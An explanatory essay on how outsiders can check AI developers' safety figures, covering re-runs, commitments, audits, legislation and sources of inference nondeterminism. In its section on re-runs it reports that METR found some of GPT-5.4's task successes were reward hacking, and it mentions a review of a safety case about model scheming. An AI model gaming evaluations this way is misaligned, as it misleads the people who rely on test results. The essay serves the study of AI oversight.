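# Re-running AI measurements as evidence, compared with developers' own safety claims and testimony

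## How does a re-run differ from a safety claim or testimony?

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous behaviour before release and publish the results, often as a few percentages in a long document. A reader outside the company can accept such a figure because the company vouches for it, or can try to obtain it again by repeating the computation that produced it, which is called a re-run. A computer with the same program and inputs ought to return the same result no matter who owns it, so re-runs appeal to people who distrust the company.

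A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers that the developer sets during training, determine how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far. Running the finished model is called inference. Software computes those likelihoods, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. When a setting called temperature is zero, the software always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures it draws at random, but the same seed, a starting number for the random-number generator, produces the same choices.

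A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A developer that publishes the hash of its weights or test records has made a commitment. The file stays private, but if the developer later produces a different file, anyone can see that the hashes don't match. A commitment does not show that a record is true, because a false record can be hashed too. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), a paper on hardware benchmarks, states that an intact archive does not establish that a different device would reproduce the observations in it.

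Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 9,412 of 10,000 harmful prompts, or 94.12%. This example is invented, but *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) uses a nearly identical sentence as its example of a harmlessness claim. The paper lists what a reader needs to evaluate the claim: the prompts, the protocol for judging responses, the scoring rubric and an identifier for the exact version of the model. The reader needs all of these because the number is the result of a procedure, and a mistake or a lie can enter at any step. Someone chose the 10,000 prompts, and a harness (the prompts, tools, control code and retry rules around the model) fed them to the model. A judge, often a second language model, then labelled each of the 10,000 responses, and a script counted the labels.

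### Four grounds for believing the figure

Most readers have only the developer's statement. Philosophers call believing something because a speaker says it relying on testimony, and they disagree about when it is reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the main dispute. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't rest on testimony. Non-reductionists hold that people may believe what they are told unless they have a reason to doubt it.

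The dispute matters less for a refusal rate, because the developer gains from a high number, which is always a reason for doubt. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this conflict of interest. A company that competes on speed and market position also decides whether its own system is too risky to release, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. The 94.12% figure may still be correct, but anyone who believes it is trusting the developer's honesty and competence at every step, from the choice of prompts to the final count.

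Such a statement is credible mostly because the developer could lose customers, its reputation or a lawsuit if it were false. Some philosophers hold that a speaker's assurance justifies belief by itself. Critics reply that someone who overhears the words seems to have as much reason to believe them as the person addressed. If the critics are right, a developer's formal assurance supports the figure only through the losses the developer risks by giving a false one, and it suffers those losses only if the error comes out. A whistleblower or a correction from inside the company might expose the error. Bad behaviour by the model after release would raise suspicion but would hardly test the figure, since the public does not send the model those 10,000 prompts.

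The encyclopedia's example of well-earned trust is a friend who says he has a new puppy. You can go to his house and look, and after enough visits you have a track record to rely on. Readers of safety documents can seldom check claims this way. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) asked developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that can be assessed using evidence and argument. A claim such as "Our model refused 9,412 of 10,000 prompts" is falsifiable in principle, but outsiders can't test it while the developer withholds the prompts and the weights.

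How much an outside assessor's report is worth as evidence depends heavily on what the assessor did. The 2026 auditing paper sorts audits into four assurance levels. At the lowest level, an assessor spends a few weeks prompting the model remotely, reads some internal documents and largely accepts the company's own representations. At the next level, the assessor works for months, reproduces a sample of the company's internal evaluations and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues expect this second kind of audit to catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results but not sophisticated fraud, because the assessor still assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

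The statement "an independent assessor confirmed the 94.12%" might mean that the assessor read a memo or repeated several hundred of the prompts. Either way, members of the public who read the report still rely on testimony, though from someone with less to gain than the company. They must trust the assessor's skill, independence and access. An error would show up if the assessor's own sample disagreed with the company's records, or if a second assessor reached a different answer.

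A re-run changes what the checking party, or verifier, has to trust. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, writes the developer's claim as f(x) = y, where f is the computation (the model and the software that runs it), x is the input and y is the reported output. The verifier computes f(x) on separate hardware and compares the result with y, so it doesn't have to trust the developer's honesty about the arithmetic. If response 3,107 is a refusal in the developer's record but a recipe in the re-run, the verifier can point to the token where the two diverge, which it couldn't do by examining the developer's statement alone.

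The verifier still needs to trust some things, including their own machines. They also need to have received the weights that the claim is about. *Safety cases we can check together*, a forum post on public replay of AI tests, points out that outsiders currently cannot confirm that the tested system is the one in use, or that the transcript of the test is complete. A product may keep its name while the model behind it changes. A commitment to the weights and the record, published before the verifier picks what to check, closes part of this gap. Honest re-runs of a computation also do not always match. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), four of twenty repeated runs of a fixed model on a fixed input produced different tokens. Cankaya got bit-for-bit agreement, but only after holding the relevant hardware and software conditions fixed. Without a record of those conditions, a mismatch may have an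 innocent cause.

The last ground for trust is a cryptographic proof, which the developer generates alongside an output to show that a particular committed model produced it. The verifier checks the proof without repeating the computation and, in the zero-knowledge variety, without learning the weights. In *Seal, Then Sample*, checking one such proof for a model with 70 billion weights took 46 seconds on an ordinary processor, though running the model and preparing the proof took nearly 14 hours. Trust then depends on the mathematics, the code that implements it and the commitment. *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditing scheme for commercial models, has the owner publish a commitment to the model it claims to run and then proves selected answers against it, within a numerical tolerance. The check should catch a false claim about the committed model, but if the owner committed to the wrong model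 at the start, the proofs would still be valid.

### Re-running, replication and validity

A re-run and a proof both check whether the developer carried out the computation it describes. Neither shows whether the result would recur under fresh conditions or whether the test measures safety at all, though people often assume that a positive answer settles both questions.

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, with near bitwise agreement expected in many cases. It defines replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data. Usage varies across fields. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses "replication testing" for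 re-running a developer's evaluation, which the National Academies would call reproducing it. A claim that a safety result "replicated" could therefore mean either that someone re-ran the same evaluation or that a new study with its own data found consistent results.

A re-run of the refusal test uses the same prompts and seeds, so it should return 9,412 refusals, and on the same 9,412 prompts. If it returns 9,380, the discrepancy needs an explanation. A replication might draw a new set of 10,000 prompts from the same pool, and a count of 9,380 would then be no evidence against the developer, because sampling alone could easily produce that difference. If the draws are independent, the standard error of the refusal rate is √(0.9412 × 0.0588 / 10,000), or about 0.24 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two draws is √2 times as large. The second count would therefore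 fall within about 65 of the first, between roughly 9,347 and 9,477, about 95% of the time.

Replication can also reveal instability that a re-run hides because it repeats the same settings. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, running each prompt at four temperatures with five seeds per temperature, for a total of 70,080 responses. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received different labels in different runs. Temperature accounts for some of this, but when only the seed varied, at the highest temperature, the share was still about 13% to 24%. These models have 7 to 12 billion weights, so the percentages may not carry over to the largest systems. At any model size, though, an exact re-run with seed 42 confirms only what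 happened with seed 42 and gives no information about seed 43. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out, so the overall refusal rate can stay steady while the labels for many individual prompts change.

Reproducing a measurement does not show that it is valid. In Larsen's data, two judge models labelled the same responses from Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models. One judge's labels gave a refusal rate of 83.1% and the other's gave 79.3%, because the judges differed in what they counted as a refusal. A verifier who re-ran the scoring with the first judge could reproduce 83.1% exactly without learning which judge was right.

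A re-run can reproduce a misleading result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test of its GPT-5.4 model by METR, an independent evaluation organisation. METR measures tasks by how long they take humans, and estimates the longest task a model can complete at a given reliability. Its first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes were reward hacking, meaning that the model had exploited a shortcut to earn credit without doing the work. When METR excluded those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The first estimate had been computed correctly, so an exact re-run would have produced 13 hours again.

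The Frontier Model Forum treats re-running tests and reviewing their methodology as different jobs. A methodology reviewer might ask whether a hacking exercise tests real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving. But the reviewer works from documents and will miss a bug that appears only when the code runs. Re-running the tests is good at finding such bugs, so neither job replaces the other.

### From "94.12% refused" to "safe enough to release"

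"The model refused 94.12% of these prompts" describes an event, while "The model is safe enough to release" is a judgement that depends on a standard of what is enough. Vishwarupe and colleagues call these descriptive and normative claims. Under their rule, a claim is normative if a research paper uses it in the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion to argue for a deployment decision, a model's position relative to a danger threshold, or the adequacy of a safeguard. The same percentage can therefore be just a measurement in one paper and part of a safety argument in another.

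A re-run bears directly on the descriptive claim, but reaching the judgement also requires somebody to look at the 588 prompts that the model did not refuse. In Larsen's Llama data, the model complied with requests involving copyrighted text 45.9% of the time, while its behaviour on self-harm prompts was almost perfectly consistent. A release might be defensible if the 588 failures were mostly song lyrics, but not if they were mostly instructions for nerve agents, and the refusal rate would be 94.12% either way. Somebody also has to consider how people will use the model, because a user who is refused can send the request again, and repeating it may be enough to get an answer where the model's decision varies from seed to seed.

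*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives a limit on how far a safety benchmark that finds no harm can shift a reasonable person towards believing the model safe. A laboratory can calculate this limit before it runs the test, while it can still change the design. The paper also finds that a benchmark of affordable size does provide real evidence about rates of harm above a certain threshold. Re-running the benchmark cannot raise the limit, because the calculation already assumes that the reported result is true.

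*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's case that its models could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims of their own. The reviewers tried to score the evidence numerically but left point estimates out of their main text because the probabilities were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The main disputes were over whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to deployment.

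## How many published safety claims can outsiders check?

An outsider can re-run a test only if the developer has published enough about it. *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury's paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, estimates how often that happens. Chaudhury used a six-field reproducibility rubric to score 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators, relying only on the information that came with each claim. About 13 of the claims, or 21%, were directly verifiable.

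The most common problems were ambiguous wording, an incomplete protocol and lack of access to the context of the test. The invented claim about 9,412 refusals would have all three if the developer didn't say how it counts half-answers, left out the number of attempts per prompt and withheld the prompts. The first two problems look much easier to fix than the third, because clarifying the wording and protocol would take the developer a few paragraphs, whereas releasing the prompts might be dangerous.

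Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and 61 claims is a small sample. Even if they were a random sample of all such claims, the true share could plausibly be between 13% and 33%. A claim that fails the rubric may also still be true.

A larger audit for the same conference, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, points in a similar direction. It graded 412 claims from 68 model cards (the documents that developers publish alongside their models) and 24 reports from HELM, a public benchmarking project. On a three-point scale, 38.1% of all claims were rated well supported. Among safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% had no substantiation. A claim can be well documented without being repeatable, so Mahule's percentages and Chaudhury's don't measure quite the same thing.

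Published results often omit mundane details needed to re-run the tests. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and looked for the minimum details that a re-run would need. For an ordinary benchmark, these were the temperature and the maximum response length. For tests in which the model uses tools over many steps, they also included the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the required details. The minimum does not include the seed or the hardware, so an exact re-run might be impossible even for the remaining 3.5%.

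In the 180 cases where a developer and an outside party had both published results for the same model and benchmark, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers' entries contained none. A blank can mean that nobody recorded the setting, so this is weak evidence of deliberate secrecy, but a verifier still lacks the settings needed to re-run the test.

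### Are the most important claims the hardest to check?

In most of machine learning, more consequential results face stronger demands for disclosure. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the reverse is often true of safety claims about the most capable models, a pattern they call an "evidential inversion". A paper on image recognition typically comes with code, weights and a fixed test set, while a safety benchmark tends to yield one summary statistic. When testers report that a model gives no meaningful help with weapons, readers usually get a few paragraphs of prose and no protocol. A conclusion that a model poses low systemic risk may have almost no traceable method behind it.

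Vishwarupe and colleagues based this ranking on judgement, not a count. Mahule's lower figure for safety claims supports it. Reuel and colleagues' database complicates it, because developer-only reporting was much rarer for safety benchmarks (0.8%) than for tests of multi-step tasks (15.1%). The ranking and the database are probably both right, but about different kinds of test. Anyone with access to a model can run a public safety benchmark on it, but not everyone can run the private tests behind a release decision.

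Vishwarupe and colleagues also rely on a yearly index that scores AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. Most of the figures they take from it are correct. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, which averaged 40.69 out of 100. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters because a model can answer a question from memory if it saw that question in training. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists six companies that scored zero on basic information about the model: Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

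The trend is less clear. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that a weighted average for flagship developers fell 9 points in a year, while the index's headline figure fell 17 points, from 58 in 2024. Neither number cleanly measures growing secrecy because, as Stanford CRFM explains, the 2025 edition changed the indicators, raised the bar for several and added four companies, two of which tied for the lowest score. Some of the decline does reflect reduced disclosure. Wan and colleagues note that in 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used in training, but in 2025 it did not.

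### What happens when someone else runs the test

Direct comparisons between a developer's result and an outsider's are rare. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark. Of the pairs with several reports, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than 5%. Among the 181 groups of results that came from different organisations, 94 (51.9%) exceeded that threshold.

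This result is less damning than it sounds, because the threshold doesn't allow for chance. If a model has an even chance of passing each of 100 questions, two honest runs will differ by more than five percentage points over 40% of the time. Differences in set-up add to this variation. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, has 500 tasks. Anthropic reported a score for its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model on 489 of them, and OpenAI has used a subset of 477 since its o3-mini model. A model that solves 300 of those 477 tasks scores 62.9%. On all 500, it could score anywhere from 60.0% to 64.6%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solves. The companies also gave their models different tools and averaged over different numbers of runs. An outsider needs to know the settings to rule out these innocent causes, and most reports omit them.

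Outsiders can also run their own tests on a model, which is useful but doesn't check the developer's figures. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute and CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, each published an evaluation of it. But third parties could not reproduce Anthropic's safety claims, because the company had redacted key sections of its risk report and its capability tests relied substantially on internal methods. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose this case because they regard it as the most cooperative current disclosure.

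### Why developers withhold tests, and confidential review

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) observe in *Don't Trust the Process* that companies usually justify limits on access by citing trade secrets, privacy and security. They add that the same limits make it easier for a company to misrepresent how well its system performs. The security argument is strongest for tests of dangerous knowledge, because a good set of prompts about nerve agents, with a rubric for recognising a correct answer, is partly a guide to making nerve agents. Publishing prompts can also spoil the test, since later models may be trained on them.

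Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that some material has to stay secret. They propose to the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that the strength of a claim should depend on who has been able to examine the evidence. By default, authors publicly release the prompts, code, rubrics and version identifiers, and the claim gets full ordinary weight. If release would create a material risk, a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material instead. The public then sees a summary of methods and results, the reasons for any redactions and a statement of what the reviewers covered, and the claim counts as strong but qualified evidence. If even confidential review is not feasible, authors may mention the result as context but may not use it to argue that a model falls below a danger threshold or is fit for release.

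Under these rules, the developer could split up the refusal test, publishing the prompts about song lyrics and fraud and showing the panel the ones about weapons. It would also have to say which version of the model it tested, whether the usual safeguards were running, and how often the judge model makes mistakes.

The panel would have five to seven members, all unaffiliated academics or staff from government AI safety institutes. They would serve three-year terms and stand aside from any case involving someone they had worked with in the previous five years. Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that the pool of qualified people is small and overlaps with the companies under review. They also want to limit the pilot to just five papers per conference cycle.

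A more basic objection is that companies can publish without a conference's approval. The reply is that companies want the prestige of peer review and that regulators give peer-reviewed work more weight. This seems right for research papers, but it doesn't help much with the safety documents that companies post on their own websites when they release a model. A figure like 94.12% is most likely to appear in one of those documents.

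### When a developer's word deserves belief

If outsiders can check only a minority of claims, they have to rely on the developer's testimony for the rest or ignore them. Ignoring them would be a mistake, because a developer's statement is much more credible under some conditions than under others.

A track record is the most familiar of these. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores 16 companies on eight promises they made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 52%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. On securing model weights against theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores reflect only what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero may have kept its promise without saying so, but a promise kept in secret can't build a track record. A record of keeping promises is also only loosely relevant to whether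 a company reports its measurements accurately. A track record of accurate reporting would require someone to have checked the company's earlier measurements, and the missing settings are a problem there too.

Under some laws, a developer that gives a false figure also risks a fine. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most capable models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation. A Utah bill introduced in 2026 contains a similar prohibition, civil penalties and whistleblower protections.

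There is no equivalent federal statute yet. A House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, including the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments. It would forbid them to "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" or convey a false impression in that report, again with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. LegiScan's page on the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that it was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees, with no later action as of September. OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In October, Stiffler's *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (2026) reported a separate Senate proposal and described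 the efforts of states, companies and the White House as uncoordinated. If the House bill passes, it may also override state rules. Its pre-emption clause targets SB 53 and related laws in New York and Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

These rules would cover the refusal rate only in some circumstances. The House bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A false figure about nerve-agent prompts could fall under this definition, but one about copyrighted lyrics would not. The word "knowingly" also excludes honest mistakes, so the developer would not break this rule if a bug in the counting script led it to publish 9,412 refusals instead of 9,142.

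How well a fine deters false claims depends on its size and the chance of getting caught. The bill allows up to $1 million per violation and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. If a court applied that rule to a false report left online for a year, the maximum fine would be $365 million. The expected fine would be about $180 million with a 50% chance of exposure, but only $3.65 million with a 1% chance, which is trivial for a company in the bill's top tier, with revenue above $5 billion over three years. Checking some claims therefore makes a developer's testimony more credible even on the claims nobody checks, provided that the developer couldn't predict which ones would go unchecked.

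The chance that a false safety claim will be exposed is probably low at present. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that privacy and consumer-protection agencies probably lack the AI expertise to investigate misleading disclosures about training data. Safety measurements seem at least as hard for them to investigate. Private lawsuits may catch some of what the agencies miss. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, warn companies that their mandatory disclosures can now be compared with what they tell investors and customers. A lawyer could use a discrepancy, such as 94.12% in one document and 91% in another, but this comparison won't catch a company that repeats the same wrong number everywhere.

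Agreement among several assessors helps if they are independent. Suppose an assessor is three times as likely to endorse the refusal rate when it is correct as when it is wrong, and a reader starts at 50% confidence that it is correct. One endorsement raises that confidence to 75%. Three independent endorsements multiply the odds by 27, which raises it to about 96%. But if all three assessors only read the same company memo, the second and third endorsements add almost nothing, and the reader's confidence should stay near 75%. A public list of outside assessors rarely shows whether their endorsements were independent.

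Whistleblower protection addresses a different kind of error, deliberate misreporting. An employee who has already seen the raw transcripts can contradict a false figure without anyone granting them access, so a company that wants to lie has to keep every such employee quiet. If staff can speak safely and nobody does, their silence is some evidence against fraud, but hardly any against a bug that nobody noticed.

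### Auditors between the developer and the public

Investors can't inspect a company's books, so an outside auditor does it and signs a public opinion. Brundage and colleagues want something similar for AI, which they call frontier AI auditing. Auditors would use deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and assess its practices against relevant standards. They would audit the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because a test of one model can miss risks that arise from weak security or poor decision-making.

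An auditor of this kind could receive the 10,000 prompts under a non-disclosure agreement, repeat some of them on the company's premises and publish an opinion on the 94.12%. The public would still be relying on testimony, but from someone who had re-run part of the test. Brundage and colleagues say current practice peaks at the lowest of their four assurance levels, which they recommend as a baseline for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach the next level soon. They consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest.

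Much of the proposal is meant to make auditors credible. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, observe cooling-off periods when moving to or from the industry, and choose their own metrics instead of confirming the company's. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient firm. An oversight body like the one that supervises US accounting firms could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Conclusions would expire when their assumptions no longer held, since a model update can make an accurate opinion misleading within days.

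The proposal doesn't fully resolve how auditors should be paid. An auditor paid by the companies it audits has a reason to please them, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives. The FRONTIER Act would let developers pay their auditors, but it would ban payment that depends on the result and ban either side from holding a financial interest in the other. This would remove the most direct incentive to please the developer, though an auditor may still hope to be hired again.

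The bill would also allow audits that don't re-run any measurements. Its annual compliance audit would check whether a large developer has followed its own published safety framework. The auditor must have access to all information reasonably necessary for this and must describe the methods used, but nothing in the list of required contents calls for repeating a measurement. For the very largest developers, the bill adds assessments at least every six months by licensed verification organisations, which would judge whether the company's risk controls are adequate and would propose their own methods when they apply for a licence. Some might choose to re-run tests, but others could review the company's records and sign the report without running the model.

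## Why can the same model return different values for the same input?

Suppose an auditor obtains the weights and the 10,000 prompts, repeats the refusal test at temperature zero and counts 9,405 refusals instead of the developer's 9,412. The developer may have misreported its result, but an honest developer that ran the test twice on its own servers could also get two different counts because of the way computers add numbers.

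### Rounding and the order of a sum

Computers usually store fractions in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits plus an exponent that sets the scale. A computer that kept three decimal digits could store 1,230 and 23.4, but it would have to round their sum, 1,253.4, to 1,250. Any addition can lose digits this way, and the loss depends on which numbers the computer adds first. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post from September 2025, gives an extreme example, in which 1e20 means a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

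- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Adding 0.1 to 1e20 changes nothing because 0.1 is too small to affect any digit the computer keeps, so subtracting 1e20 leaves 0. If the two large numbers cancel first, the result is 0.1. The same post takes eight numbers whose true sum is zero, adds them in 10,000 random orders, and gets 102 different totals.

Language models usually round much more coarsely than this because they work in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the sum 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1 as an example. The next BF16 number after 1 is 1.0078125. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043, which is more than half of that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078125. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again. In a 32-bit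 format, both orders produced the same result.

GPUs, the chips that run most large models, reduce the problem somewhat. In the calculations Cankaya emulated, the GPU kept running totals in 32 bits and rounded to BF16 only when it stored a result. This way, the order of addition changes fewer of the stored numbers, but it still changes some.

### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

A model mostly multiplies matrices, and each number in the resulting matrix is a sum, often of thousands of terms. Each layer takes the previous layer's results as input, so a difference in the last digit of one sum spreads through later layers. The final layer produces a score for every possible next token. At temperature zero, the model picks the highest-scoring token, so a tiny change in the scores can change its choice only when the top two tokens are almost tied.

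Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, observed one of these ties when they ran the same prompt several times on an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU. At step 280 of the answer, one token's score was 24.625 in one run and 24.5 in another. These are adjacent values in BF16, but the difference was enough to reverse the order of the top two tokens. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the token "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run and trailed it by 46.64% to 46.65% in another.

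Once one token changes, the model computes every later token from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated 512-token answers to 350 requests, one request at a time, and then repeated the requests on a server handling several at once. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first mismatch, most pairs diverged again almost immediately.

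A near-tie is more likely to occur in a long answer. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups that differed in the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. For one reasoning model with 7 billion weights, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, or about three of the competition's 30 questions. On a test with 500 questions, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. Doing all the arithmetic in 32 bits reduced these standard deviations to 0 and 0.12 points.

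### Randomness and hidden conditions

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and when they use an atomic add, an operation in which many threads add to the same memory cell, their results are added in whatever order they finish. The hardware guarantees that every contribution counts but not the order, so the total can change from run to run even if nothing else does. People often blame this effect of parallel computing when a model returns different values for the same input.

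Thinking Machines Lab points out that running a finished model almost never involves atomic adds. Repeating the same matrix product 1,000 times on a GPU gives identical bits every time. Atomic adds are more common in training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes replacing them with separate buffers that the chip sums in a fixed order.

Some true randomness remains when people run finished models. Cankaya traced one case to atomic adds in certain kernels (GPU programs that each perform a single operation) that handle weights compressed to integers. Qi and colleagues found that Nvidia's default attention software on the H100 gave varying results even with one request at a time, and that the variation disappeared when they switched to different software. *EigenAI* (2026), a paper on a commercial service with checkable outputs, mentions another cause,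 faulty memory, which the service's developers addressed by turning on error correction.

Apart from such cases, anyone who knows the conditions can repeat the results. In Cankaya's tests, different cards of the same GPU model returned identical bits, but major updates to Nvidia's software libraries changed the AI model's internal values by 1% to 5%. EigenAI's developers got matching hashes in all 10,000 runs on H100s, but none of the outputs matched between an H100 and an older A100.

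A developer can record the chip and the software version once, but the batch size is harder to record because it changes from moment to moment on a busy server.

### Why other people's requests matter

Servers process many users' requests together because a GPU working on one request at a time would sit mostly idle. GPU software divides up the work differently depending on how much there is, so the other requests in the batch can affect the result of yours, though they would have no effect in exact arithmetic.

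*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers on a GPU with two processors. If only one request needs the sum, each processor adds two of the numbers, and the GPU computes (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests each need such a sum, both processors stay busy without splitting any of them, so a single processor computes each sum from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The rounding can therefore differ even when the numbers are the same.

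In Cankaya's experiments, the number of other requests often affected the result, but their content never did. It is easy to write a kernel with this dependence by accident. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined 83 published kernels written by AI agents and found 19 whose results depended on the batch. One of them calculated directly from the batch size how many pieces to split a sum into.

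Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw between tokens, but the scores still depend on the batch, which users can't control because it depends on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion weights, at temperature zero. The model returned 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and the other 8 said "New York City". When the lab substituted kernels that add in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

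When a model's wording changes between runs, the substance often stays the same. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1,319 school mathematics problems and changed only the load on the server. The text of the response changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% because some of the changes fixed mistakes and others introduced them.

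Refusals seem to be fairly stable too. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) ran safety prompts through three small models under different batch conditions. Automated scoring found that 0.51% of the safety labels changed. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. At that rate, about 16 of the 10,000 labels in the invented refusal test would change, so the auditor's count of 9,405 would not be suspicious, but a count of 9,142 would be. The rate ranged from zero to 2.39% across Kadadekar's larger set of 15 models, so an auditor would want to measure it for the model in question.

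Larsen found that labels differed between runs for an average of 7.8% of prompts at temperature zero and 19.4% at the highest temperature. The seed has no effect at temperature zero, so the differences there must come from the computation or from the judge model. The judge is a plausible source, because most of the changes Kadadekar reviewed by hand were scoring errors, such as the scorer failing to recognise a reworded refusal.

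Above temperature zero, if all the requests in a batch share one sequence of random numbers, a request can also get a different number when it moves to another slot, even with the same seed. Zhao and colleagues solve this by giving each request its own random-number generator. SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models, computes the random numbers from each request's seed, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*. Even so, Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded answers changed whenever another request in the batch used a different method of choosing tokens.

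### Kernels that give the same result in any batch

A batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for each request in the same order no matter how many other requests there are. Operations that treat each number separately already have this property, so Thinking Machines Lab had to rewrite only three operations, all of which involve sums. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a mode that builds on these kernels, and vLLM, another popular open-source serving program, has a similar mode.

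**Normalisation** rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, using the average of their squares. The simplest invariant kernel gives each token's whole list to one processor. If there are more tokens than processors, each processor works through several lists in turn, and the order of addition within each list stays the same. With very few tokens, the invariant kernel leaves some processors idle, whereas an ordinary kernel would split the lists to use them, which changes the order of addition.

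**Matrix products** work similarly. The kernel cuts the result into rectangular tiles, and one processor computes every sum in a tile from start to finish. A result with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, cut into tiles of 128 by 128, yields 64 tiles, which leaves 68 of an H100's 132 processors idle. Ordinary software would use the idle processors by splitting each sum between processors, a technique called split-K. It may also switch to different chip instructions for small batches, and these can add numbers in a different order. Thinking Machines Lab avoided both by using one fixed configuration for every batch size.

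**Attention** is harder. It combines information from all the earlier tokens in the text, whose values the server stores in a cache, so the sums get longer as the text grows. While writing an answer, the model processes only one new token per request at a time, so a long text would leave most of the GPU idle unless the kernel split the sum into pieces. Ordinary kernels choose the number of pieces according to how busy the GPU is, so they might divide 1,000 cached entries into four pieces of 250 on one occasion and two of 500 on another. The invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces, so it always divides 1,000 entries into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

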